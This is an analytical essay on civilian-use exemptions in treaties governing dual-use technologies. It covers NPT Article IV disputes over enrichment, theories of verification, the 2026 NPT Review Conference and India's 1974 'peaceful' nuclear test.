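# Civilian-use exemptions in treaties on dual-use technologies: legitimacy, hedging and compliance

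## What a civilian-use exemption is and what it does

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The same hall of centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or, if its operators run the uranium through again, material for a bomb. Technology is dual-use if it has both civil and military applications, or both safe and dangerous ones. Governments that want to ban the weapon seldom want to give up the electricity, so they write civilian-use exemptions. These are treaty rules that leave an activity permitted because its purpose, scale or user is civil. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 all contain them. Draft agreements on frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day, also contain them, though none was in force in October 2026.

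The Carnegie Endowment (2014) observed that every plan to promote nuclear energy since the mid-1940s has had to deal in some way with its dual use.

### Two processes and some terms

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to roughly 3 to 5 per cent for most power reactors and about 90 per cent for a weapon. The step from reactor fuel to weapon material is smaller than these percentages suggest. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and loses no uranium-235, it must remove about 825 of the 993 other atoms to reach 4 per cent, but only about 167 more to reach 90 per cent. Reprocessing, by contrast, yields plutonium, which forms from some of the uranium in reactor fuel as the reactor runs. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and chemically separates the plutonium,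 which can go into new reactor fuel or a bomb.

A state that runs such plants has latency, the technical ability to make a weapon that it has not made. Latency can arise without any military intention. A state hedges when it deliberately builds, lawfully or nearly so, the means to make a forbidden item quickly, without deciding to make it. Levite, writing on nuclear programmes, placed hedging between pursuing a weapon and abandoning that pursuit. Breakout time is how long a state needs to produce the forbidden item once it decides to break the limit. A monograph from the Washington Institute describes two overt ways of breaking out of the NPT. A state can make weapons-grade material in its declared plants, in breach of the treaty, or it can leave the treaty first and then build the bomb.

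The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in permitted use. Safeguards are mainly meant to detect diversion, the moving of declared civil material or equipment to a forbidden use. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary applies the term "diversion" only to nuclear material. For most NPT members, its definition includes removal "for purposes unknown", so inspectors need not prove that the material was meant for a bomb. The glossary has a separate term, misuse, for acts such as putting undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium.

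Compliance means keeping to a treaty's obligations, which is different from serving its aim. A state that hedges carefully can comply fully while moving closer to a weapon every year. Legitimacy is the belief among states that the rules are fair enough to deserve obedience without coercion. It matters because inspections alone cannot make a treaty work. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) argue that the peaceful use of nuclear energy rests primarily on the commitment of states, with the IAEA as verifier.

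### Five forms of exemption

Treaty drafters have several ways to leave civil activity free.

- A declared right: Article IV of the NPT affirms that members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.
- A purpose test: the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids a toxic chemical intended for a weapon and permits the same chemical for industry or medicine.
- A size threshold: a state with very little nuclear material can set aside many of the usual safeguards procedures.
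- An excluded class of user or site: full safeguards do not reach uranium that is still in a mine or an ore-processing plant.
- A licence granted case by case: a state may ask the IAEA to exempt particular material, such as plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238.

The first two examples exempt an activity from the ban but still let inspectors monitor it. The other three, all from the IAEA glossary, exempt material from some or all monitoring, which can make it hard to check whether a state qualifies for the exemption. Under the small-quantities text of 1974, a state below the threshold did not have to give the IAEA an initial report on its material or access for inspections, so the agency was poorly placed to confirm that the state was below the threshold. The IAEA's Board of Governors conceded this weakness in 2005 and approved a new text that restores both requirements and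 excludes any state with a planned or existing nuclear facility. Exemptions can also cover military uses. The standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw fuel from safeguards while the fuel powers a naval reactor.

### Two opposed effects

A civilian-use exemption makes it easier for states to join a treaty. A state that signs can keep its power stations, vaccine plants or chemical industry, and the rules look fairer to governments that would otherwise see them as protecting a rich country's monopoly. But the same exemption also provides cover, skills and equipment to a government that wants the weapon or wants to be close to having it.

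Civilian exemptions gave cover for weapons work before nuclear treaties existed. The Treaty of Versailles restricted arms manufacture in Germany after 1919 but allowed civilian industry to continue, partly because Germany argued that it needed factories to pay reparations. Allied inspectors had some 7,000 factories to check, and had to tell machinery for general use from machinery meant specially for war material. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) cites the historian Richard Shuster's finding that one firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under the guise of railway work. American officials expected nuclear energy to provide similar cover before the NPT existed. In 1957 the CIA judged that a country with fairly large civilian reactors and processing plants would need relatively little extra investment to start a weapons programme.

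Accessions would be evidence for the first effect, especially by states that held out until the exemption entered the text. They are weak evidence on their own, since states also join under pressure from allies or because they never wanted the weapon. The reasons states give for joining are further evidence, and those given in private cables count for more than those given in speeches at a signing ceremony. The strongest evidence would be a state that could build the weapon and made the exemption a condition of its signature.

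The evidence for the second effect is violations, exits from the treaty, and breakout time, which is how long a state would need to make a weapon. A violation counts against an exemption if the violator used declared plants, civil purchases or staff trained in the civil programme. A secret site that used none of these does not count, because it would have existed under a total ban too. An exit counts if the state built its capacity while in the treaty and kept it after leaving. A shrinking breakout time counts even if no state violates the treaty, so a record of compliance alone would not show it.

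### When can inspectors police the line?

An exemption permits some activities and forbids others, and the technology itself affects whether anyone can tell which a state is engaged in. Vaynman and Volpe explain this through a trade-off. An arms control agreement must give each party enough information to catch the others cheating (the detection problem), but the same information can expose weaknesses unrelated to the agreement (the disclosure problem). Two properties of a technology determine how severe each problem is.

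Distinguishability is how easy it is to tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. It has four components: physical characteristics, the overlap between civil and military development, patterns of deployment, and the speed of conversion between uses. Warships are easy to distinguish because big guns and heavy armour are hard to hide and a merchant hull takes a long time to convert. Military uses of biotechnology are harder to identify, since some lethal agents are microscopic and also have peaceful uses.

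Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civil economy. It is higher when the technology has many uses and a low marginal cost, and the higher it is, the more an inspection reveals. An inspector who examines a widely used technology also learns about other weapons that share its parts or are kept nearby, factories the state would mobilise in wartime, and trade secrets. Inspecting a technology with few uses exposes much less; inspecting an atomic energy programme, for example, reveals little about a country's tanks.

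Crossing the two properties gives four zones.

| Zone | Military use easy to distinguish? | Widely integrated? | Expected result | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Yes | No | Best prospects for agreement | 2 |
| Detection constraint | No | No | Agreement possible, with intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities | 6 |
| Disclosure constraint | Yes | Yes | Agreement possible, with national intelligence or restricted inspection | 16 |
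| Dead zone | No | Yes | Most options fail | 5 |

To test this, Vaynman and Volpe assembled a list of 24 armament technologies, from artillery to cyber weapons. They included every weapon or weapon platform that states had used in the modern era, and checked the list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. Five technologies changed character over time and are counted twice, making 29 episodes. In a case study of each episode, they scored the components qualitatively, weighed them to reach an overall rating of high or low, and then searched agreements and negotiating records for signs that worries about detection or disclosure shaped the outcome. By their own grading, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

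Rockets are the most persuasive case study, because the technology changed while the two rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space launchers and missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the strategic arms talks of that decade produced limits. Vaynman and Volpe argue that better spy satellites don't explain the change, because American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space facilities by 1962 and lacked only a way to tell the two programmes apart.

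Satellites moved in the opposite direction as spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, since any craft that could repair a satellite might also wreck one. By the 1980s both armies and shipping companies depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first, Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans, who regarded it as civilian, struggled to find a way to prove it. The Reagan administration reported in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban without cooperative measures, and that those measures might disclose too much. This is the dead zone, where an agreement needs inspections that would reveal more than states can accept. Cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006 and biotechnology since 1953 are also in it. Of these, only biotechnology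 has a treaty, and that treaty has no verification provisions. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) repeats this forecast, and Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, qualifies it for large computing clusters.

States can do without inspectors when the military version of a technology is easy to recognise. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped battleships without cooperative monitoring because intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction. Nuclear technology has only a few uses, but its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. An American official noted in 1967 that governments could often find a nuclear facility by their own means but usually could not tell what went on inside without inspection. States accepted inspection because it put only a narrow set of secrets at risk. West German officials worried that year that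 the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they raised no military objection beyond the nuclear programme, and they saw a benefit in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

### Limits of the theory

Vaynman and Volpe study the effect of technology by assuming all else is equal. They do not deny that power, domestic politics and enforcement matter, but they leave open how these interact with technology. The Biological Weapons Convention shows how much this assumption leaves out. Daley points out that talks on a verification protocol for the convention also failed because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, though he thinks the physical nature of the technology made those disputes harder to settle.

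The coding is also somewhat suspect. Chemical technology and post-1953 biotechnology receive identical scores, as both are rated hard to distinguish, little integrated in the armed forces and highly integrated in the economy. Yet the paper puts chemistry in the detection zone, which fits its treaty's intrusive inspections, and biology in the dead zone, which fits its treaty's lack of inspections. It bases chemistry's placement on the niche military role of chemical weapons, but describes biological weapons in the same terms. The theory is also hard to disprove in the two middle zones. The failed missile freeze of the 1960s and the successful NPT both count as strong support for the same hypothesis, because the theory predicts the kind of obstacle states will meet but not whether they will overcome it.

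Case selection is another concern, which Vaynman and Volpe discuss in their appendix. They exclude components and means of production, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. Most of these would fall in the dead zone and appear to support the theory, although states have had little reason to limit them anyway. The same reasoning might have excluded motor vehicles, which remain in the data and count as strong support. The data also combine agreements between equals with export controls and terms imposed on defeated powers. In an imposed settlement, the victor's power may fully explain the terms.

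For exemptions, the theory's largest gap is that it is meant to explain whether states can reach an agreement and what inspection they will accept, but not how members behave afterwards within the permitted zone. It treats the whole nuclear record from 1945 to 2020 as a single episode. Good inspection catches diversion, but it doesn't stop a state that declares every centrifuge from adding more. The State Department recognised this problem in June 1968, weeks before the NPT opened for signature, when it concluded that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programmes would also be the closest to a bomb.

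## The bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

American officials had known of this problem for 22 years. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how to control atomic energy internationally. The group, chaired by Tennessee Valley Authority head David Lilienthal, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants set out to design an inspection system but ended up rejecting the idea, concluding unanimously that inspection could not by itself provide security while nations remained free to produce bomb material for civil purposes.

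### The alternative of international ownership

Because civil and military work were so alike, a promise not to build bombs would rest on good faith, and the consultants doubted that inspectors could make up for this. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from mine to weapon. They would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not look for a plant that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Yet able scientists would not want a career in auditing. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant of the type then used to enrich uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and track where scientists worked. Such inspection would challenge the host government's good faith every day, and suspicion between rivals would itself be a reason to start a secret programme.

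The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to own all uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Governments and companies could still use radioactive tracers, run small research reactors and, under licence, generate electricity with fuel that the Authority had "denatured" by mixing it with material that made it hard to use in a bomb. The Authority's own plants would produce about half of all atomic power.

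The plan was attractive because inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's purpose. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a national mine is a violation whatever its owner means to do with the ore. The plan dropped the purpose test for the dangerous steps and left nations only the activities that the consultants considered safe under light supervision. Even these activities carried some risk, because the consultants accepted that a government could remove the denaturant with a large effort. They thought that a government might need two or three years to turn the fuel from one power reactor into a small number of weapons.

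The United States took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. The plan probably never had a chance. Carl Robichaud, in Asterisk, quotes a recollection by the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, who was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower took a different course in December 1953. In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly, he proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, farming and medicine. The IAEA was founded in 1957 to spread civil nuclear technology and to check that recipients did not use its help for military purposes. It had no monopoly on mines or fuel plants. National governments still ran the dangerous activities and the agency inspected them, the arrangement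 the consultants of 1946 had warned against.

Most of the sharing took place under agreements between governments. The United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training, and Robichaud describes the programme as an extension of American soft power. According to *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel* (Sokolski and Squassoni, 2025), the US Atomic Energy Commission counted on monopolising the world market in enriched uranium and keeping the methods of making fuel secret. But reprocessing and centrifuge technology began to spread in the 1950s.

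In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. The secret study behind his forecast named eight possible newcomers: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. When treaty negotiations started in earnest in 1965, many governments were already planning or building their own fuel plants, so international ownership would have meant taking those plants away from them.

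### Who gave up what

The treaty divides its members into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The table summarises the main duties in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

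| Article | Applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Transfer no nuclear explosives to anyone, and help no non-nuclear-weapon state to get them |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Receive, make or acquire no nuclear explosives, and seek no help in making them |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities |
| III | All members | Export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards |
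| IV | All members | Facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of civil nuclear technology; those able to do so help others to develop it |
| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |

The exchange is uneven. Non-nuclear-weapon states accept an immediate ban on acquiring nuclear weapons and inspections to verify it. The five nuclear powers keep their weapons, and Article III does not require them to accept safeguards at home. Article I restricts them little unless they want to transfer nuclear weapons, and Article VI, which would demand the most of them, has no deadline. Non-nuclear-weapon states could therefore expect to benefit early only from Article IV.

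### The wording of Article IV

The exemption is in the first paragraph of the article, which begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. This wording protects a freedom that already exists. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026), written after a 30-year State Department career in nuclear policy, also concludes that the treaty recognises a right that states hold as sovereigns, and neither grants nor enlarges it. The word "inalienable" stresses that a state does not give up the right by joining, but it does not make the right unlimited.

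The phrase "without discrimination" means that the treaty cannot be read as giving one member less freedom than another to use nuclear technology for civilian purposes. The phrase appears in the paragraph on what states may do for themselves, but not in the second paragraph, which covers trade and assistance. It therefore gives only weak support to the claim that suppliers must sell to everyone on equal terms.

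The words "in conformity with Articles I and II" limit the right in Article IV. For a non-nuclear-weapon state, the right ends where the manufacture of a nuclear explosive begins, but the treaty does not define manufacture. Machining a bomb core plainly counts, while enriching more uranium than a country's reactors need may or may not. Goodman treats safeguards as a further limit. Article IV does not mention them, but Article III separately requires them, so the right does not protect a secret enrichment plant even if its owner wants only fuel.

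### Does Article IV protect enrichment?

Sokolski and Squassoni deny that members have any right to make nuclear fuel, pointing out that the treaty never mentions one. During the negotiations, some countries proposed an amendment recognizing a right to the "entire fuel cycle", but it failed. A Wall Street Journal commentary attributes the amendment to Mexico. Diplomats from Britain, Sweden and a few developing countries argued that the treaty should not allow fuel-making at all, because it came too close to bomb-making. They were assured that the negotiators would deal with this later, but that never happened. New Paradigms Forum adds that the right in Article IV covers "nuclear energy" and not any particular technology.

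A right to make fuel peacefully is safe only if inspectors can tell in time when the work stops being peaceful. Sokolski and Squassoni, citing the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, say they can't, and that any country that makes fuel could make bombs within weeks or months.

The contrary reading starts from the principle that states keep every freedom they have not signed away. Sasan Karimi of the University of Tehran defends this reading in Tehran Times' *Enrichment under the NPT, JCPOA, and UNSR2231*, a reply to Sokolski and Squassoni. He relies on the legal scholar Daniel Joyner, who holds that the treaty's prohibitions must be explicit. On this reading, a member may enrich under safeguards because no article forbids enrichment. Karimi is defending Iran's programme, but the argument would apply equally to any member.

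The treaty's text favours Karimi on this point. Article III allows members to export equipment for processing or producing "special fissionable material" to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful purposes if safeguards apply. That term covers plutonium and enriched uranium. Regulating this trade would be odd if the buyers could not lawfully use the equipment. The clause isn't conclusive, since ordinary reactors also produce plutonium, but it is hard to reconcile with an implicit ban on fuel-making.

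The failed amendments are weaker evidence than Sokolski and Squassoni suggest. Refusing to guarantee something does not forbid it, and the negotiators did not adopt the ban that the British and Swedish diplomats wanted either. The Wall Street Journal commentary attributes the failure of Mexico's amendment to the diplomats' objection, but by Sokolski and Squassoni's own account, the negotiators put off considering the objection and never ruled on it.

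Goodman reports that American negotiators told other governments at the time that the treaty did not prohibit enriching uranium, or stockpiling the product, if both were under safeguards. The Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. Goodman considers the American statements authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the negotiating committee, drafted the text together and decided together how to respond to amendments. States therefore signed after one of the two principal drafters had told them that safeguarded enrichment was lawful.

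Part of the quarrel comes from the two meanings of "right". A state has a right to do something in the weak sense if doing it breaks no rule, and in the strong sense only if other states must help it or leave it alone. NPT members have the weak right to enrich uranium for civil use under safeguards, but not the strong one. The United States made clear in the negotiations that the duty to facilitate exchange would not override its export controls or compel any supplier to sell. The Security Council can also restrict a state's nuclear programme under the UN Charter, as it did with Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

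The technical argument still holds as a case for changing the rules. President George W. Bush used it that way in February 2004, when, according to The New Atlantis, he called the treaty's promise of civil technology a "loophole", which implies that the treaty permits what he objected to. American officials had seen the loophole before the treaty was in force. Records published as the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* show that they used the term "nuclear pregnancy" for the condition that a member could lawfully reach.

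### Why states joined

Shaker (2016), whose history of the negotiations first appeared in 1980, calls Article IV compensation to the non-nuclear-weapon states for renouncing nuclear weapons. He adds that most of these states had never considered acquiring such weapons, so the article was a "gratuitous gain" for them. This weakens the idea that Article IV persuaded them to forgo nuclear weapons, since it cannot explain the restraint of states that would have abstained anyway. It may still explain why those states signed the treaty and accepted inspections.

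Security mattered more to the states that could have built a weapon. The objections in the declassified American records are mostly about neighbours and rank. India had "China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines", Australia feared that security in the western Pacific might worsen, and Italy resented "second-class status". According to the Acronym Institute, states that were giving up the nuclear option asked early in the negotiations for assurances that the nuclear powers would not attack them and would come to their aid if anyone else attacked them with nuclear weapons.

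Allies already had the protection of NATO or the Soviet Union, which Robichaud describes as transactional because a country had to drop its nuclear ambitions to get it. He also cites archival research by Jonathan Hunt, which suggests that bargains inside the alliances restrained regional powers alongside the public bargain in the treaty. Robichaud thinks a general norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or threats. Such a norm is a form of legitimacy, though it owes at least as much to horror at Hiroshima as to the offer of reactors. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a lecture on the treaty, likewise rejects the popular view that the NPT rests equally on civil technology, non-proliferation and disarmament, and calls that view diplomatically convenient.

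The best evidence for the treaty's promise of civilian use comes from Latin America. In April 1968, the Mexican president instructed his delegation to amend the text so that more states would support it (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Memorandum for Presidential Approval*, 1968). In June, García Robles told his government that the superpowers had accepted some of the Latin American proposals (García Robles, *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles*, 1968). Argentina and Brazil acknowledged the treaty's value but still would not support it while it banned peaceful nuclear explosions.

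This is close to the strongest kind of evidence, which would be a capable state refusing to sign unless it kept its freedom to pursue civilian uses. But a peaceful nuclear explosive is physically a bomb, and Robichaud lists both countries among those that stayed outside the treaty, some of which had active weapons programmes. Their demand may have protected hopes of industrial use, a military option or both.

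Alliances and security fears seem to have decided the hard cases. The promise of civilian nuclear technology removed a reason to refuse, and the American assurance on enrichment suggests that some governments wanted to be sure their plants would be allowed before they signed. The promise also proved durable. When members met in 1995 to decide whether to extend the treaty, most statements addressed disarmament under Article VI, and the Acronym Institute found no country that attacked the peaceful-use foundation of the bargain. The members extended the treaty indefinitely.

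### Haves, have-nots and the charge of a broken promise

Critics complain that the non-proliferation system divides states into nuclear haves and have-nots. Five treaty members may keep their weapons, and Israel, which never joined, has an arsenal that the IAEA does not inspect. Karimi argues that this turns nuclear governance into a tool of alliances, and reports that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, has long called the system neo-colonial. Reaching Critical Will records that non-aligned members have also argued that they deserved better security guarantees in return for forgoing nuclear weapons.

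The other part of the complaint is that the civil promise did not bring what members expected. At first it brought little. In 1968 a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states proposed a special nuclear programme within the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The UNDP's administrator replied that its policy was not to approve autonomous programmes. Shaker found that for several years only about 2 per cent of the UNDP's technical assistance money, roughly a million dollars a year, went to nuclear technology. The World Bank said it would judge reactors by the same criteria as any other project. Few developing countries could meet those criteria, partly because the bank did not count the indirect benefits of introducing nuclear technology.

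Goodman calculates that the IAEA's annual spending on assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50 per cent more than rising prices, population growth and new members can explain. He credits the NPT with part of the growth, because donors gave extra money to projects in member states. That is plausible, but his figures do not establish the cause. The sum is also small compared with the billions of dollars that a single large power reactor costs.

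Developing countries are angriest about export controls. They argue that the "fullest possible exchange" should include the whole fuel cycle, and that the treaty does not distinguish "sensitive" technology from the rest. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, makes that distinction by applying stricter controls to enrichment and reprocessing. Goodman finds little empirical evidence that the controls infringe anyone's rights, and suppliers say the controls make trade easier by giving sellers confidence that buyers won't misuse the goods. The suppliers have the better legal case, because the treaty's negotiators rejected amendments that would have obliged suppliers to provide nuclear fuel.

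Legitimacy, however, depends on whether members think the rules are fair. Even Sokolski and Squassoni, who want stricter limits on fuel-making for every country, complain that the United States allowed its European allies and Japan to separate plutonium while it tried to stop others. Karimi, who concludes that the restrictions should be looser, also describes a practice that favours America's friends. In 2004 Bush offered reliable fuel supplies to countries that would renounce enrichment and reprocessing, and some governments suspected a scheme to take away their rights.

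### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only by consensus. Goodman, writing shortly before the 2026 conference in New York, predicted that language on rights could gain consensus only if it quoted or referred to the treaty without elaboration. The dispute over enrichment surfaced in the first days, when the American representative, Christopher Yeaw, called Iran's "inalienable right" to enrich "imaginary" on 29 April, according to Energy Central. His claim is hard to reconcile with the assurances of 1968, unless he meant that Iran had forfeited its right by breaking other articles.

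The 2026 NPT review conference adopted nothing on peaceful uses or any other matter of substance. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts of a final document. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) quotes him as saying that his goal was "to make everyone equally unhappy". According to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, the draft would have reaffirmed members' commitments on disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy under effective safeguards.

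The talks broke down on 22 May. The last draft still had brackets, which mark disputed text, around a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (Thomas, 2026), circulated the next day, describes the disagreement between the United States and Iran over singling out one country in this way. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) reports that this was the third review conference in a row to end without consensus.

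Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes broad support throughout the conference for peaceful nuclear energy under safeguards; the members were divided over other issues. The conference's failure left Article IV unchanged, with no agreed answer on enrichment. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

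## India's 1974 test and the promise of peaceful use

India sat on the committee that negotiated the NPT but refused to sign it. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested a bomb in October 1964. The treaty recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state but would have barred India from ever building nuclear weapons. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) recounts that V. C. Trivedi, the Indian delegate, compared the nuclear powers to a 17th-century emperor who banned drinking while being a drunkard himself.

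India therefore broke no duty under the treaty when it exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The dispute was over its promises to Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, and to the United States, which had supplied the reactor's heavy water. Both suppliers had required India to use what they provided for "peaceful purposes" without settling whether an explosion could be peaceful.

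### The reactor, the heavy water and the plutonium

Canada supplied the reactor under the Colombo Plan, an aid scheme for developing countries in the Commonwealth. The reactor, named CIRUS after Canada, India and the United States, started up in 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so India could fuel it without an enrichment plant. A reactor of this kind needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, such as heavy water, in which a heavier isotope replaces ordinary hydrogen.

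The two pledges differed in scope. The Canadian agreement, as quoted by Abraham and Ramana, covered the reactor and "any products resulting from its use", which include plutonium. The American contract of March 1960 restricted the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". That clause, reproduced in a State Department (1970) cable, does not mention plutonium. Neither agreement provided for IAEA inspection. The agency's safeguards did not exist when Canada and India made theirs, and Weiss notes that the United States attached no safeguards to the heavy water.

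CIRUS alone could not give India a bomb, because the plutonium still had to be separated from the used fuel. In 1959 Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic programme, bought reprocessing designs from Vitro International, an arm of the American company that had worked on the newest plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. Indian engineers adapted the designs and built a plant at Trombay, which began operating in 1964. Since India had built it, no supplier's safeguards applied. Sarkar (2022) writes in *Ploughshares and Swords* that the sale of the designs was legitimate and uncontroversial at the time.

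Bhabha had a civil reason for wanting plutonium. In 1958 he had presented a three-stage plan in which natural-uranium reactors would produce plutonium, the plutonium would fuel breeder reactors, and later breeders would run on thorium, which India has in large amounts. He had also worked to limit international inspections. When governments negotiated the IAEA's statute in 1956, the United States wanted the agency to decide how much plutonium each country could keep for civil use. India and the Soviet Union opposed this, and the compromise let countries keep the plutonium they produced. Bhabha complained that safeguards on aid would lead to "an infinite chain of control", because they would apply to the material through every later use.

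### Plowshare and Article V

The idea that a nuclear explosion could be peaceful came from the American weapons laboratories. In 1957 they began Project Plowshare under the physicist Edward Teller to find engineering uses for underground blasts. *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Sarkar, 2012) lists proposed uses including hollowing out storage for oil and gas, putting out fires in wells and breaking down heavy oil in shale. The Soviet Union had similar ambitions. Abraham and Ramana regard peaceful nuclear explosions as a way for weapons designers to present their work as constructive.

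The category of peaceful nuclear explosions solved a political problem for India. After the Chinese test of 1964, Bhabha pressed for a bomb, while Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri publicly opposed nuclear weapons. They compromised on a peaceful explosive. NTI's *India Nuclear Overview* dates Shastri's approval of theoretical work to November 1964, the same month he told parliament about devices that could dig big tunnels and clear away mountains. Bhabha took his public cost estimates from an American paper on Plowshare and put the price of a two-megaton explosion at $600,000.

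Some American officials were willing to help. Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser whom the Johnson administration sent to India in January 1965, listed underground explosions for harbours and reservoirs among possible joint projects. Arms control specialists in Washington rejected the idea because of the proliferation risk.

Negotiators of the NPT faced the same difficulty, because some non-nuclear-weapon states, including India, wanted the right to carry out their own peaceful explosions. Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon members from making any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. In compensation, the nuclear powers would carry out peaceful explosions for them under Article V and share the benefits without discrimination. Weiss found in 2010 that no country had ever taken up the offer. The United States and Russia have since concluded that nuclear explosions have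 no advantage over conventional ones for civil engineering.

### The warnings

Western governments foresaw both the test and the legal argument India would make for it. In 1966 a British government panel judged that India could disguise an underground test as a peaceful one and so avoid the charge of breaking its agreement with Canada. The panel estimated the cost at about £1 million, which it considered negligible compared with what India had already spent on nuclear work. The same year, Pakistan alleged that an Indian test was imminent, and India dismissed the claim as baseless.

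Firstpost, citing declassified records, reports that Canadian inspectors left CIRUS in June 1968 worried by data that suggested work on a nuclear device. About two years later, India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau then warned India directly not to use Canadian plutonium for any kind of nuclear device.

The United States also warned India, in an aide-memoire (a formal diplomatic note) on 16 November 1970, that it would not accept the use of CIRUS plutonium in any explosive as research into peaceful uses. American officials reasoned that peaceful and military explosives use the same technology, so developing one was "tantamount" to developing the other. India did not accept this reading and, according to the National Security Archive, insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for "any peaceful purposes", including explosives.

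In February 1972 State Department analysts predicted that India would probably call an explosive device consistent with its agreements. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes a White House preoccupied with Vietnam, Moscow and Beijing, and the warnings carried little weight. A State Department official told the Canadians in March 1972 that any punishment would depend on whether a test "violated existing agreements", which was the point in dispute. That August American intelligence analysts estimated a roughly even chance that India had decided to test, and reporting on the subject then dropped off for 20 months.

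### The explosion and the dispute over it

India detonated the device, which had a yield of about 12 kilotons, under the desert at Pokhran in Rajasthan. Two hours later Foreign Secretary Kewal Singh called David Schneider, the senior American diplomat then in Delhi. Singh told him that India needed the technology for mining and earth-moving and remained committed to avoiding military use. Schneider replied that Washington would be shocked, because it did not believe anyone could tell a peaceful explosion from a military one.

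India's legal case was fairly strong. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which India had joined, allowed underground explosions. The two supply agreements permitted peaceful uses and did not expressly ban explosives. Both superpowers had conducted explosions they called peaceful, and the IAEA had discussed the subject throughout the 1960s. In January 1975 two of the scientists responsible, Raja Ramanna and R. Chidambaram, gave an IAEA committee a technical account of the experiment and defended it as a study of industrial uses. Sarkar also cites Article V in India's favour, but this is the weakest part of the case, because the article promises benefits only to treaty members and does not permit even them to explode a device.

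Trudeau called the test a "betrayal", Firstpost reports, and Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment. The Soviet Union, which had tried to discourage the test beforehand, took over as supplier.

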